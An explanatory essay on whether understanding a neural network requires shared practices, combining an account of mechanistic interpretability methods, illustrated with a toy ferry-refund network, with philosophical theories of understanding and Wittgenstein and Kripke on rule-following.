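# Does understanding a neural network require shared practices between researchers and models?

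## What researchers look for inside a neural network, and what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability research explains an artificial neural network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. Researchers search a trained network for parts that respond to something recognisable, such as a bridge, a French noun or a late train, and describe the network's behaviour in terms of those parts. These descriptions use human words. Philosophers in the tradition of Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that words get their meaning from shared activities in which people can correct one another, and a network takes no obvious part in those activities. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether an explanation in such words can still amount to understanding the network.

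### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that passes a list of numbers encoding an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as turning every negative result into zero. A unit that produces one such result is a neuron. The last layer gives the output. In an image classifier, this is a score for each category, and in a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, it is a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random. A training procedure then compares the network's outputs with the desired ones over many examples, each time shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

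A network's activation at an internal point is the list of numbers it computes there while processing a particular input. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

Suppose, for example, that a ferry company trains a small network on old messages from passengers and a record of which passengers its clerks sent a refund form. The network has a layer of three neurons just before the output, so each message produces an activation of three numbers. The output is the first number plus the second minus the third, and the company sends a form whenever the output is above zero.

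| Message | Activation | Amount along (0.6, 0.8, 0) | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 9:15 is running late" | (3, 4, 1) | 5 | 6 |
| "We docked an hour behind schedule" | (2.4, 3.2, 2) | 4 | 3.6 |
| "Where do I buy a ticket?" | (1, 0, 2) | 0.6 | −1 |
| "Can I bring my dog?" | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | −3 |

The first neuron is active for late boats and also for a question about tickets, so it is a little hard to interpret on its own. A combination of neurons is clearer. The third column measures how far each activation lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Both messages about late boats have high values, and the other two have values near zero. A researcher who finds the same pattern in a few thousand more messages may propose that the network represents lateness along this direction. Lateness is then a feature,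 and the word "delay" that the researcher writes next to it is a feature label.

Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, and many researchers think they represent more features than they have neurons. They can do this if the directions for different features are almost perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates others.

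Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the internal component and sometimes for the property of the input. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. In the ferry network, the vehicle is the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which anyone can check by arithmetic. It is harder to establish whether its content is delay.

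### How researchers find and test features

A researcher can look for a feature by training a probe, a small classifier whose input is the activation. The researcher sorts some messages into those about delays and those about other things, then fits the probe to tell the two groups apart using only the three numbers. If it succeeds, the activation carries information about delay, but the network may not use that information. The researcher also has to have the concept of delay in mind before starting.

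A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without any such list of concepts, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list of candidate features. For the ferry network, a list of ten entries might include (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the autoencoder would rewrite (3, 4, 1) as five times the first plus the second. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the inputs on which an entry is strongest and suggests a label. Some entries are hard to label. Here (0, 0, 1) is present in all four messages and strongest in the one about the dog, and no short label obviously fits. According to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), most current tools work with learned features of this kind, with directions, or with separate models that describe activations in ordinary language, and few work with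 single neurons.

Neither method shows by itself that a feature affects the output. To test this, researchers use an intervention, which means they change an activation or remove a part of the network and see what happens to the output. If they subtract the first message's whole amount along the "delay" direction, its activation changes from (3, 4, 1) to (0, 0, 1), the score drops from 6 to −1, and the passenger gets no form. If they add the same amount to the message about the dog, its activation becomes (3, 4, 3), the score rises to 4, and the company sends a refund form to a passenger who wanted to travel with a pet.

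These experiments correspond to three conditions that an activation should meet before anyone says it represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take them from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

- Information: the activation correlates with the property strongly enough for a probe to work. In symbols, the mutual information I(h(x); Z) between the activation h(x) and the property Z is high.
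- Use: removing the information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: putting the information where it does not belong makes the network treat an input as having a property that it lacks.

Meeting the conditions takes more care than the toy case suggests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and measure its uncertainty, as a statistician would.

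The right label for a feature can remain uncertain even after thorough testing. The clerks gave refunds for late boats, so "delay" and "refund due" apply to nearly the same old messages, and the direction meets all three conditions under either label. Suppose a new message about a cancelled crossing scores 4.5 along this direction. "Delay" now looks too narrow, and the researcher might switch to "disruption". Testing more inputs will rule out more candidate labels, but only if the candidates differ on an input someone tries.

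Features also act on one another. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, describes its approach as finding features first and then the circuits through which they interact. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a well-known example from language models. Given the text "ABABA", a model can predict "B" using induction heads, components that look for an earlier "A" and work with others that pick up what came after it. Some researchers would call this a fragment of an explanation, because it leaves out how the model first recognises the text as a repeating pattern, and they want an unbroken causal path from input to output.

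### The word "mechanistic"

That disagreement is partly about what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe found the term used for four things: work that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, any work that describes a network's internals, work by members of a particular research community, and all interpretability research.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, when most interpretability research used saliency maps to study image classifiers. These maps highlight the pixels that matter most to an output. Critics had begun to doubt them, and Olah wanted a name that set the study of circuits apart. In 2021 this line of research moved to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had already been publishing analyses of networks' linguistic structure since at least 2016 and running their own workshop since 2018. *Unboxing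 the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that the older community thought the newcomers ignored its results, while the newcomers thought their detailed mechanisms went deeper. The term now covers even more kinds of work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

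Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define the term by the kind of explanation researchers seek, and set four requirements. The explanation must concern the network itself, not a larger product built around it. It must be "ontic", meaning that it refers to things really present in the network, not convenient fictions. It must trace causes step by step, and experiments must be able to refute it. "The network sends forms to late passengers because the company wants to keep its customers" may be a true remark about the ferry company, but it fails because it gives a purpose instead of a mechanism. This causal sense matters most for a question about understanding, because the looser senses describe only where researchers looked or which community they belong to, not what they explained.

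### Complete access without understanding

Researchers who have a network's weights can read every one of them, compute every activation, and repeat any experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. Yet these researchers commonly say that they do not understand the networks they study.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) is an early statement of the puzzle. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand that code fairly easily. Training then sets millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording reported that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They thought a compact description was missing.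 Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Nobody has found such a summary for Go. Researchers at the time also could not readily shrink networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the shrunken versions meant nothing to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that much of what a network learns is detail about the world, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and that no short description of it exists. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues more hopefully that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values should be available, though it grants that a satisfying one is not guaranteed.

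Seven years after Lillicrap and Kording wrote, the tools are much better and the disagreement continues. Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. In a companion study of another model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave short descriptions of neurons to a second model, which could then tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). The two percentages conflict less than they appear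 to, because Cammarata counts parts whose function a person can state, while Hilton's figure is for the workings of the whole model. Someone could know what each of a million neurons responds to without being able to explain how they jointly produce a proof or a lie. How much of that further knowledge is needed for understanding depends on what understanding is, and philosophers of science have several theories about that.

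### Three questions about understanding

The question here is whether a researcher understands the network. It is one of three questions about understanding and neural networks, and arguments about one often turn into arguments about another.

Beckmann and Queloz address a separate question, whether the network itself understands anything. They look inside language models for evidence of three tiers of understanding: having concepts, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. Their leading example of the lowest tier is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and for pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and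 Queloz regard a feature that responds to such varied inputs and controls behaviour in this way as a functional counterpart of a human concept. Even if they are right, whether anyone understands the model remains a separate question. An engineer can completely understand a pocket calculator that understands nothing, and a person can fail to follow an expert's thinking.

People may also use a network to learn about the world. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects computers will soon solve problems in ways that physicists cannot follow. He calls this prospect a "dystopia of future science". His worry is about understanding physics, with the network as the means. A chemist could likewise learn from a network that a certain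 molecule kills a certain bacterium and confirm it in a dish without knowing how the network arrived at it. Still, the question of understanding the world through a network is related to the question of understanding the network itself. Beckmann and Queloz endorse the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that what people can understand with a model depends partly on how much understanding there is in it.

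### Three meanings of "shared practice"

A shared practice is an activity in which several participants use a concept and can correct one another's use of it. In work on neural networks, the phrase can refer to three arrangements, and whether understanding requires a shared practice seems to be a different question for each.

The first kind of shared practice is among researchers, and consists of the methods, words and standards they use to study networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no explanation of a network is free of human theory. Even a sparse autoencoder, which receives no list of concepts, is built on the assumptions that features add together and that only a few are active at once. If two researchers disagree over the labels "delay" and "disruption", they settle the matter with tests that both accept. They use the ferry network as evidence, but it takes no part in the discussion.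 Few people would deny that understanding needs a practice of this kind, since a label that no colleague could check would be worth little. This requirement raises no special difficulty for interpretability.

An exchange with the model requires much more, because the model itself must use concepts, respond to correction and be able to correct the researcher. The reason for requiring such an exchange comes from Wittgenstein and from Saul Kripke's reading of him. As *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) presents their view, no fact about an isolated system settles what would count as continuing correctly, and "correctness is stabilized only within shared practice." On this view, the ferry network's three numbers don't determine whether a high score for a cancelled crossing is a mistake about delays or a correct detection of disruptions. That would take a standard of correctness, something that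 makes one application of a concept right and another wrong. If only an exchange with the model could supply that standard, nobody could understand the ferry network beyond its arithmetic, because a device that outputs one score cannot object to a label. A chatbot can at least dispute what someone says about it, so on this reading the answer may vary between networks.

Inherited usage lies between the two. The ferry network never dealt with a clerk, but the clerks' decisions determined which of its outputs counted as errors during training. A language model trained on human writing has inherited far more, while a network that learned a board game by playing against itself has inherited little beyond the rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe two accounts of how such an inheritance could supply a standard of correctness. On the first, it is enough that other people assess the model's use of a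 concept as right or wrong, which they do during training and afterwards. On the second, training selects internal states for what they contribute, which gives them the function of representing something, so a state is in error when it becomes active for anything else. It remains a question whether the traces of a practice can substitute for taking part in it. This is hardest to settle for internal directions. In the ferry case, the clerks' records settle whether a passenger should have received a form, but not whether the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) represents "delay" or "refund due", because both fit the records about equally well.

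## What philosophers of science mean by understanding

Philosophers of science who write about understanding usually mean understanding why something happens, such as why a block slides down a slope or why the ferry network sent someone a refund form. People also speak of understanding a subject or another person, and philosophers disagree about whether these are the same kind of understanding.

Understanding was an unfashionable topic for much of the twentieth century. Carl Hempel, whose work dominated the debate about explanation, wrote in 1965 that words such as "comprehensible" concern psychology and have no place in logic. Interest returned towards the end of the century. One reason, according to Höhl in *Scientific Understanding*, is that people can gain knowledge by taking an expert's word, but to understand something they seem to have to work out for themselves how the facts fit together.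 The main accounts differ over what understanding requires beyond knowledge.

### Grasping a correct explanation

On the simplest account, someone understands why a phenomenon occurs if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Strevens (2024) defends this view in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* and uses the example of a physics student to show why knowing the explanation is not enough. Gravity pulls a block on a frictionless slope straight down, but the slope also pushes on the block at right angles to its surface. The two forces add up to a force along the slope, so the block moves in that direction. A student who has learned by rote to draw the arrow for the slope's push knows the explanation but doesn't grasp that part of it. Their answer is correct and they have good reason to believe it, but in an unfamiliar problem they leave the arrow out or put it in the wrong place.

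Strevens proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise its instances. Dog owners can follow an explanation of dogs' sense of smell without a theory of what makes an animal a dog, because they can recognise dogs. They may have learned this from a teacher, but they must be able to do it without help. After the Second World War, physics laboratories hired "scanners" to search photographs of particle tracks. A talented scanner could reliably pick out protons with little idea of what a proton is. Strevens thinks such a scanner hardly grasped the property of being a proton, because the scanner depended on physicists to produce the photographs.

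Strevens adds a further condition to rule out recognition by rote. Suppose someone learns that "thrime" names a mathematical property and that the only thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29. They can now recognise every thrime, but infinitely many properties fit the list, and they do not know that a thrime is a prime number between 15 and 30. Strevens therefore requires that people recognise a property using the same abilities that enable them to think about it. Feature labels can fail in the same way, because a researcher who memorises which messages activate a direction and calls it "delay" may not know which property the messages share.

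A researcher may be able to recognise a feature in new inputs only by asking the model. If the model counts as another knower, its answers are outside help, which Strevens's account bans, so the researcher does not grasp the feature. If the model is an instrument like a microscope, which the researcher knows how to check and use, its answers contribute to the researcher's grasp. Either way, the account does not require an exchange with the model, and relying on one might count against the researcher.

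Khalifa's *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* also ties understanding to correct explanations but defines it by degrees. One person understands why something happens better than another if they grasp more of the correct explanations and the connections between them, or if their grasp is closer to scientific knowledge. A person has scientific knowledge of an explanation when they consider the plausible alternatives, compare them using the best available methods and evidence, and accept the best one on that basis, so that they could not easily have been wrong. Someone who believes a roughly true explanation without doing any of this has only minimal understanding. A researcher who tests "delay" against "refund due" on a cancelled crossing therefore understands the ferry network better than one who guesses the right label. Because many people develop the best available methods,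 anything beyond minimal understanding depends on a practice among researchers.

### Using a theory without calculating

Other philosophers think understanding is a skill. This is the view of de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, which de Regt developed in a book of 2017. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *Technological Understanding*, set out the book's two criteria, which amount to the following:

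- **Understanding phenomena:** scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself.
- **Intelligible theories:** a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation.

Kinetic theory, which treats a gas as many small moving bodies, is intelligible to physicists in this sense. They can see that heating a gas in a closed container makes the bodies move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. Similarly, a researcher may know that the ferry network's third neuron is most active for questions about dogs and lowers the score. They can then predict, without calculation, that a complaint about a late boat will score lower if the passenger also asks about a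 dog.

Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who uses it. Its qualities must suit the skills, background knowledge and aims of a scientific community, and these change over time. De Regt does not think this makes intelligibility subjective, since anyone can test whether a community's members can draw the theory's consequences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* points out that this criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible.

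An intelligible theory need not be true. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) makes intelligibility the crucial condition for understanding, so scientists can understand phenomena through idealised or even fictional models. Strevens and Khalifa, however, require an explanation that is correct or nearly so. If "delay" is a slightly wrong label for the direction in the ferry network but helps researchers foresee almost every decision, de Regt could say that they understand those decisions, while Khalifa would say that they understand them less well.

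### Compression

A logic teacher and a student who has crammed for an exam may both be able to write out a long proof. If the student forgets a line, they are lost, but the teacher can work it out again from a few principles. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, says that understanding is this ability. One person understands something better than another in a given context if they can generate more information of a kind useful in that context from an accurate and shorter description. They must also have some sense of which information matters.

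Wilkenfeld measures length with the minimum description length principle from statistics. The best hypothesis H about some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever someone must add to recover the data once they have it. Suppose a researcher wants to describe the ferry network's decisions on 1,000 messages. A bare list of yes or no for each one takes 1,000 bits. The rule "it sends a form if the message reports a late boat" might take 100 bits. If the rule is wrong about 20 messages, and picking out one message in a thousand takes about 10 bits, the total is 300. A rule that also covers missed connections might take 130 bits and leave 8 exceptions, for a total of 210. A rule with a special clause for every odd case might take 600 bits and leave no exceptions. The 210-bit description is best, and it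 probably also does better on new messages than the 600-bit rule, which has fitted the accidents of the old ones.

A person must also be able to use the description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw on both Strevens and Wilkenfeld, point out that compressing a file does not generally make its contents easier to understand. For Wilkenfeld, someone who can only start a program understands little, while a scientist who knows the theory behind it still understands that theory when the computer freezes. By this standard, researchers do not understand a model just because they can reproduce all of its outputs by running it.

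On this account, understanding does not require other people, although the context determines which information is useful. Wilkenfeld admits that the account leaves unsolved one problem from Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Two people who seem to have compressed the data into the same rule might disagree about a case that neither has encountered yet.

### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often explain things with descriptions they know to be false. The ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, and no real gas obeys it exactly. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". They draw attention to a feature the real thing shares, much as a paint sample shows the colour a wall will have. Elgin holds that people understand a subject when they have a coherent body of commitments that suits the evidence and their purposes, and some of these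 commitments may be false. She holds that a community of inquirers could endorse the standards for accepting these commitments. Höhl reports that philosophers still strongly dispute whether a false representation can provide genuine understanding. Khalifa argues that the false parts contribute nothing to understanding.

Will Fleisher applies this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Many tools explain a complicated network by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. One of them, LIME, approximates a classifier near a single input with a weighted sum of the input's features. If the ferry network sends a form in reply to "The 9:15 is running late", LIME might try versions of the message with words missing and give "late" a large weight. Critics object that such explanations are rationalisations, because the simple model works quite differently from the network.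 Fleisher replies that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still help people understand them.

Fleisher's comparison defends simple models in general, but any particular one still needs support. Physicists know roughly when the attraction between molecules becomes too strong to ignore, so they know when not to trust the ideal gas law. Someone who uses LIME may know only that its sum matches the network near one message. Kästner and Crook acknowledge in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better, but they say it does not reveal how a system works as a whole or how it will behave in new contexts.

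### Rocks and rituals

Philosophers built these accounts mainly around examples from natural science. Another tradition, known by the German name *Verstehen*, holds that understanding people requires something different. Strevens traces it through Wilhelm Dilthey and R. G. Collingwood. Peter Winch and Charles Taylor, later members of the tradition, hold that observers can understand what agents do only through the concepts those agents act on.

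Winch's best-known example is an oracle. The Azande, a people of central Africa among whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard worked in the 1920s, settled serious questions by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. They then repeated the test on a second chicken, and the verdict held only if one bird died and the other lived. An observer could measure the doses and predict the deaths accurately without realising that anybody was asking a question. The same movements could be part of a pesticide trial, but they are a consultation because the participants treat them as one and have rules for doing it properly. In "Understanding a Primitive Society" (1964), Winch argued that Evans-Pritchard had missed part of this by judging the oracle as a failed scientific hypothesis.

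Geologists decide what counts as Devonian rock, and they can misclassify a specimen or move the boundary of the period. But rocks do not classify anything, so geologists have only their own classifications to learn. In *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), Winch says that natural scientists need to follow only the rules of their own investigation, while people who study a society must also learn the rules of those they study. He compares understanding a society to an engineer's understanding of colleagues rather than of machines. He allows observers to use technical terms that the participants lack, provided they can connect them to the participants' own concepts. Businesspeople may never use the term "liquidity preference", for example, but economists can explain it through concepts that businesspeople do use, such as money and risk.

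Taylor argues in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971) that people's concepts partly make up what they do. Nobody can bargain without some idea of separate parties with their own interests. A visitor who recorded "negotiations" in a village that decides everything by consensus would be describing something nobody there was doing. Taylor did not conclude that participants are always right about themselves, and he later argued that a good interpretation compares their concepts with the observer's and may correct either.

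The interpretive tradition requires access to the standards of the agents under study, and conversation is only one way to get it. Living participants can say when an observer has misunderstood them. Historians who study monks who died eight centuries ago can't be corrected this way, but they can learn what the monks themselves counted as a mistake from their rules, letters and quarrels.

### Which of the two a network resembles

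In the same 1971 essay, Taylor sets three conditions for something to need interpretation. It must make some kind of sense, that sense must be distinguishable from the particular way it is expressed, and it must have that sense for someone. Layers of rock form a pattern but express nothing, while the oracle meets all three conditions.

The ferry network falls between them. Its "delay" direction forms a coherent pattern, and another network could represent delay with different numbers. But delay matters to the company, its clerks and its passengers, and the network's only interaction with them is returning a score. Understanding a ferry timetable similarly requires knowing something about boats and clocks, but not sharing a practice with the timetable. Anyone who wants to understand the network must know the human practice behind its training records, but can learn about that practice without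 any exchange with the network.

De Jong and De Haro describe a more modest kind of understanding that also applies to artefacts, which is the ability to recognise how to use one to achieve a practical aim. A clerk who knows when to trust the network's score has this understanding, even if they know nothing about neurons.

Chatbots are harder to classify because they produce sentences, respond to objections and sometimes raise their own. If a model acts on concepts, as some internal evidence may suggest, Winch's argument may apply to what it writes, but that would not show that the argument applies to the model's internal parts. An anthropologist has to learn the Azande's concepts to understand their oracle, but a neuroscientist can study cells in a participant's visual cortex without learning the participant's concepts. Mechanistic interpretability mostly resembles the neuroscientist's work.

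This comparison is weakest for features with labels such as "lying" or "promise". People whose cells respond to edges usually don't disagree with researchers about what an edge is. But a chatbot also uses the word "lying", and may apply it to different cases from those that activate the feature. If the model has a concept of lying, researchers need to know whether the feature corresponds to that concept or only to their own. They have a reason to ask the model questions, because they could compare its answers with the feature, but this doesn't prove that they need its agreement.

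### Networks as organisms

Kästner and Crook argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms. Hearts, unlike rocks, have functions and can malfunction, but a cardiologist does not have to learn a heart's concepts the way someone studying a ritual has to learn its participants' concepts. If features are like organs in this respect, a network's parts can malfunction even if the network itself has no standard of correctness.

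Kästner and Crook borrow a method from the philosophy of biology in which researchers break a behaviour into smaller functions, find the part responsible for each, and then put the system back together to check their account. Chris Olah's group did this with InceptionV1, an image classifier. They generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families, and found some that seemed to respond to curves. To check whether these neurons responded only to certain curved objects, the group tested them with artificial images and found that they responded to curves whatever the colour or filling. They then traced the connections back to the input, through neurons that respond to lines and simpler patterns. One member then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images much as the original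 did. The original circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the group could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

Kästner and Crook see this as the work of a community that shares skills, tools and concepts, and improves its standards as it goes. A single striking picture of what activates a neuron could mislead, so the community expects several kinds of evidence. Researchers, not the network, judge that evidence. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) extends the same method from image recognition to language models, using work from OpenAI and Anthropic.

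The account also ties explanation to a person's interests. Kästner and Crook call a system opaque to someone who does not know the elements that matter for their purposes, so the same network may be opaque to a safety inspector but clear enough to a customer. Their example of knowledge that matters for safety involves CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label in the image shows where the error came from but not why CLIP classified the apple by its label. Researchers could explain the error once they found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

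### Explanations in the network and explanations for people

Philosophers use the word "explanation" in two ways. On an ontic conception, an event's explanation consists of the things that brought it about, whether or not anyone describes them. On an epistemic conception, it is a description that makes the event understandable or predictable to someone.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, observe that on a strongly ontic conception of explanation, every network is explainable simply because it exists. They find this unhelpful, since people who ask for explainable AI want an explanation they can read. But they also deny that an explanation has to be easy to follow. Replacing one law in a deduction with ten that together imply it makes the deduction harder to follow but leaves it valid. Likewise, they hold that a complex network is hard to understand but no less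 explainable. They take interpretation to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give an extreme case of an explanation that needs this treatment, a complete record of a network's calculation on one input. The record proves that the input leads to the output. In the ferry network's record, the last step is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, which anyone can check. A large language model's record would be accurate but far too long to be useful.

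Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations in mechanistic interpretability to be ontic. This rules out "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk", which describes a chain of causes but includes an aether that doesn't exist. They allow that explanations that fail this test can still be useful rules of thumb. Elgin's idealisations might therefore help someone understand a network without qualifying as mechanistic interpretability.

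Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to show that features can be real. Physicists believe in electrons partly because it would be a miracle if theories about electrons predicted so much and electrons did not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, a network's success on new data suggests that its internal structure corresponds to something in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the effects of interventions, it probably describes that structure. The second step gives better evidence that a direction exists than that its label is correct, since rival labels such as "delay" and "refund due" can be almost equally successful.

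Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's theory (the concepts they already have, what they expect and what they find easy to follow) and on their purposes. Someone who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than someone who only wants to nudge its behaviour. An explanation that captured every detail, though, would include a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build on the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's claim that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision.

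*Explanation for Whom?* gives the example of a developer and a regulator who study the same plot of which inputs influenced a decision but disagree about whether it explains anything. They may have different questions. In the ferry company's case, the developer might want to know why scores fall for long messages, while the regulator might want to know why a particular passenger got no form.

An explanation can be ontic and still depend on the interpreter. Researchers' purposes can determine which facts about a network belong in an explanation without determining whether those facts are true. Similarly, a ferry pilot needs a harbour chart that marks depths, while a diver needs one that marks wrecks. Neither chart would serve the other person well, but both can be wrong about the same seabed.

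It is less clear which concepts an interpreter needs to begin with. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that researchers who study a network trained on proteins need a good theory of networks but only minimal knowledge of proteins, and may hope to learn about proteins from the network. Winch would expect the opposite for a human activity, where observers must first learn the participants' concepts. The ferry network seems to support both views. A researcher who had never heard of refunds could find the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), measure it and predict its effect on the score. But they would not consider "refund due" as a label, so they could not ask whether "delay" was the wrong label.

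### What each account requires

The accounts differ in how much they require of other people, and only the interpretive tradition gives a reason to require anything of the network. The last column applies each account to a researcher trying to understand a network.

| Account | What the researcher needs | Shared practice required |
|---|---|---|
| Strevens | A correct explanation whose parts they can recognise unaided | Neither |
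| Khalifa | Correct explanations, held in a way that resembles scientific knowledge | Practice among researchers, for more than minimal understanding |
| de Regt and Dieks | Skill in using a theory that is intelligible to their community | Practice among researchers |
| Wilkenfeld | A short, accurate description from which they can generate useful information | Neither |
| Elgin | Commitments, some perhaps false, that a community of inquirers could endorse | Practice among researchers |
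| Fleisher | A simplified model that captures what matters about the network | Neither |
| Winch and Taylor | The concepts on which an agent acts | Practice among researchers if the network is like a rock; if it acts on concepts, also exchange with the model or some other access to its standards |
| Kästner and Crook | An account of how the network's parts work together, from coordinated research | Practice among researchers |
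| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A testable causal explanation in terms of real parts, suited to their concepts and purposes | Practice among researchers |

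## The argument that concepts need a shared practice

The idea that concepts need a shared practice comes mainly from two parts of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In sections 185 to 242, he asks what makes it true that someone is following one rule and not another. From section 243 on, he asks whether a person could have a language that nobody else could understand.

### Continuing a series

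In section 185, a teacher has taught a pupil to write out number series and checked the work up to 1,000. The teacher then asks the pupil to continue the series "+2" past 1,000, and the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that this is going on in the same way. Perhaps the pupil took the order to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on", which is consistent with the earlier exercises.

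The teacher could explain that every step must be the same size, but the pupil might also take "same size" in an unexpected way. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), sections 198 to 201 show that interpretation alone cannot settle what a rule requires, because people can interpret any interpretation in different ways. Wittgenstein thinks that explanations end in training and custom. A signpost, for example, guides walkers only because people regularly use signposts.

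Clot-Goudard (2024) explains in *Understanding Others, Conceptual Know-How and Social World* that, on this view, to have a concept is to have mastered a technique for using a word. A teacher may guide a child's hand as the child first writes the digits from 0 to 9, but the lesson works only if the child then goes on alone as other people do. The technique also involves more than words. Clot-Goudard quotes Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, who thought that people would have no concept of length without some activity of measuring.

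### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke turned these remarks into a puzzle about addition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that they have always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

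If so, they should have answered 5. Every sum they have done fits both functions. For example, 20 and 30 make 50 under either one. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and asks only what fact about this person makes it true that they meant plus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the facts that Kripke considers and rejects. These are some of them:

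- **A general instruction.** The person may have learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as easily as "plus".
- **Simplicity.** Addition is a simpler function than quus. Kripke replies that simplicity helps people choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but does not tell them what the fact is.
- **Dispositions.** The person would in fact answer 125. But some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it departs from addition only there. People also make mistakes. If someone often forgets to carry, their dispositions match a function other than addition, yet most people would say that they mean addition and get it wrong.
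- **A machine.** The person might work like an adding machine. Real machines break down, however, and Kripke thinks that what counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended.

The sceptic grants that the person remembers everything they have ever done and thought, so the puzzle does not come from missing evidence. In this respect the person is like a researcher who can read every weight in a network.

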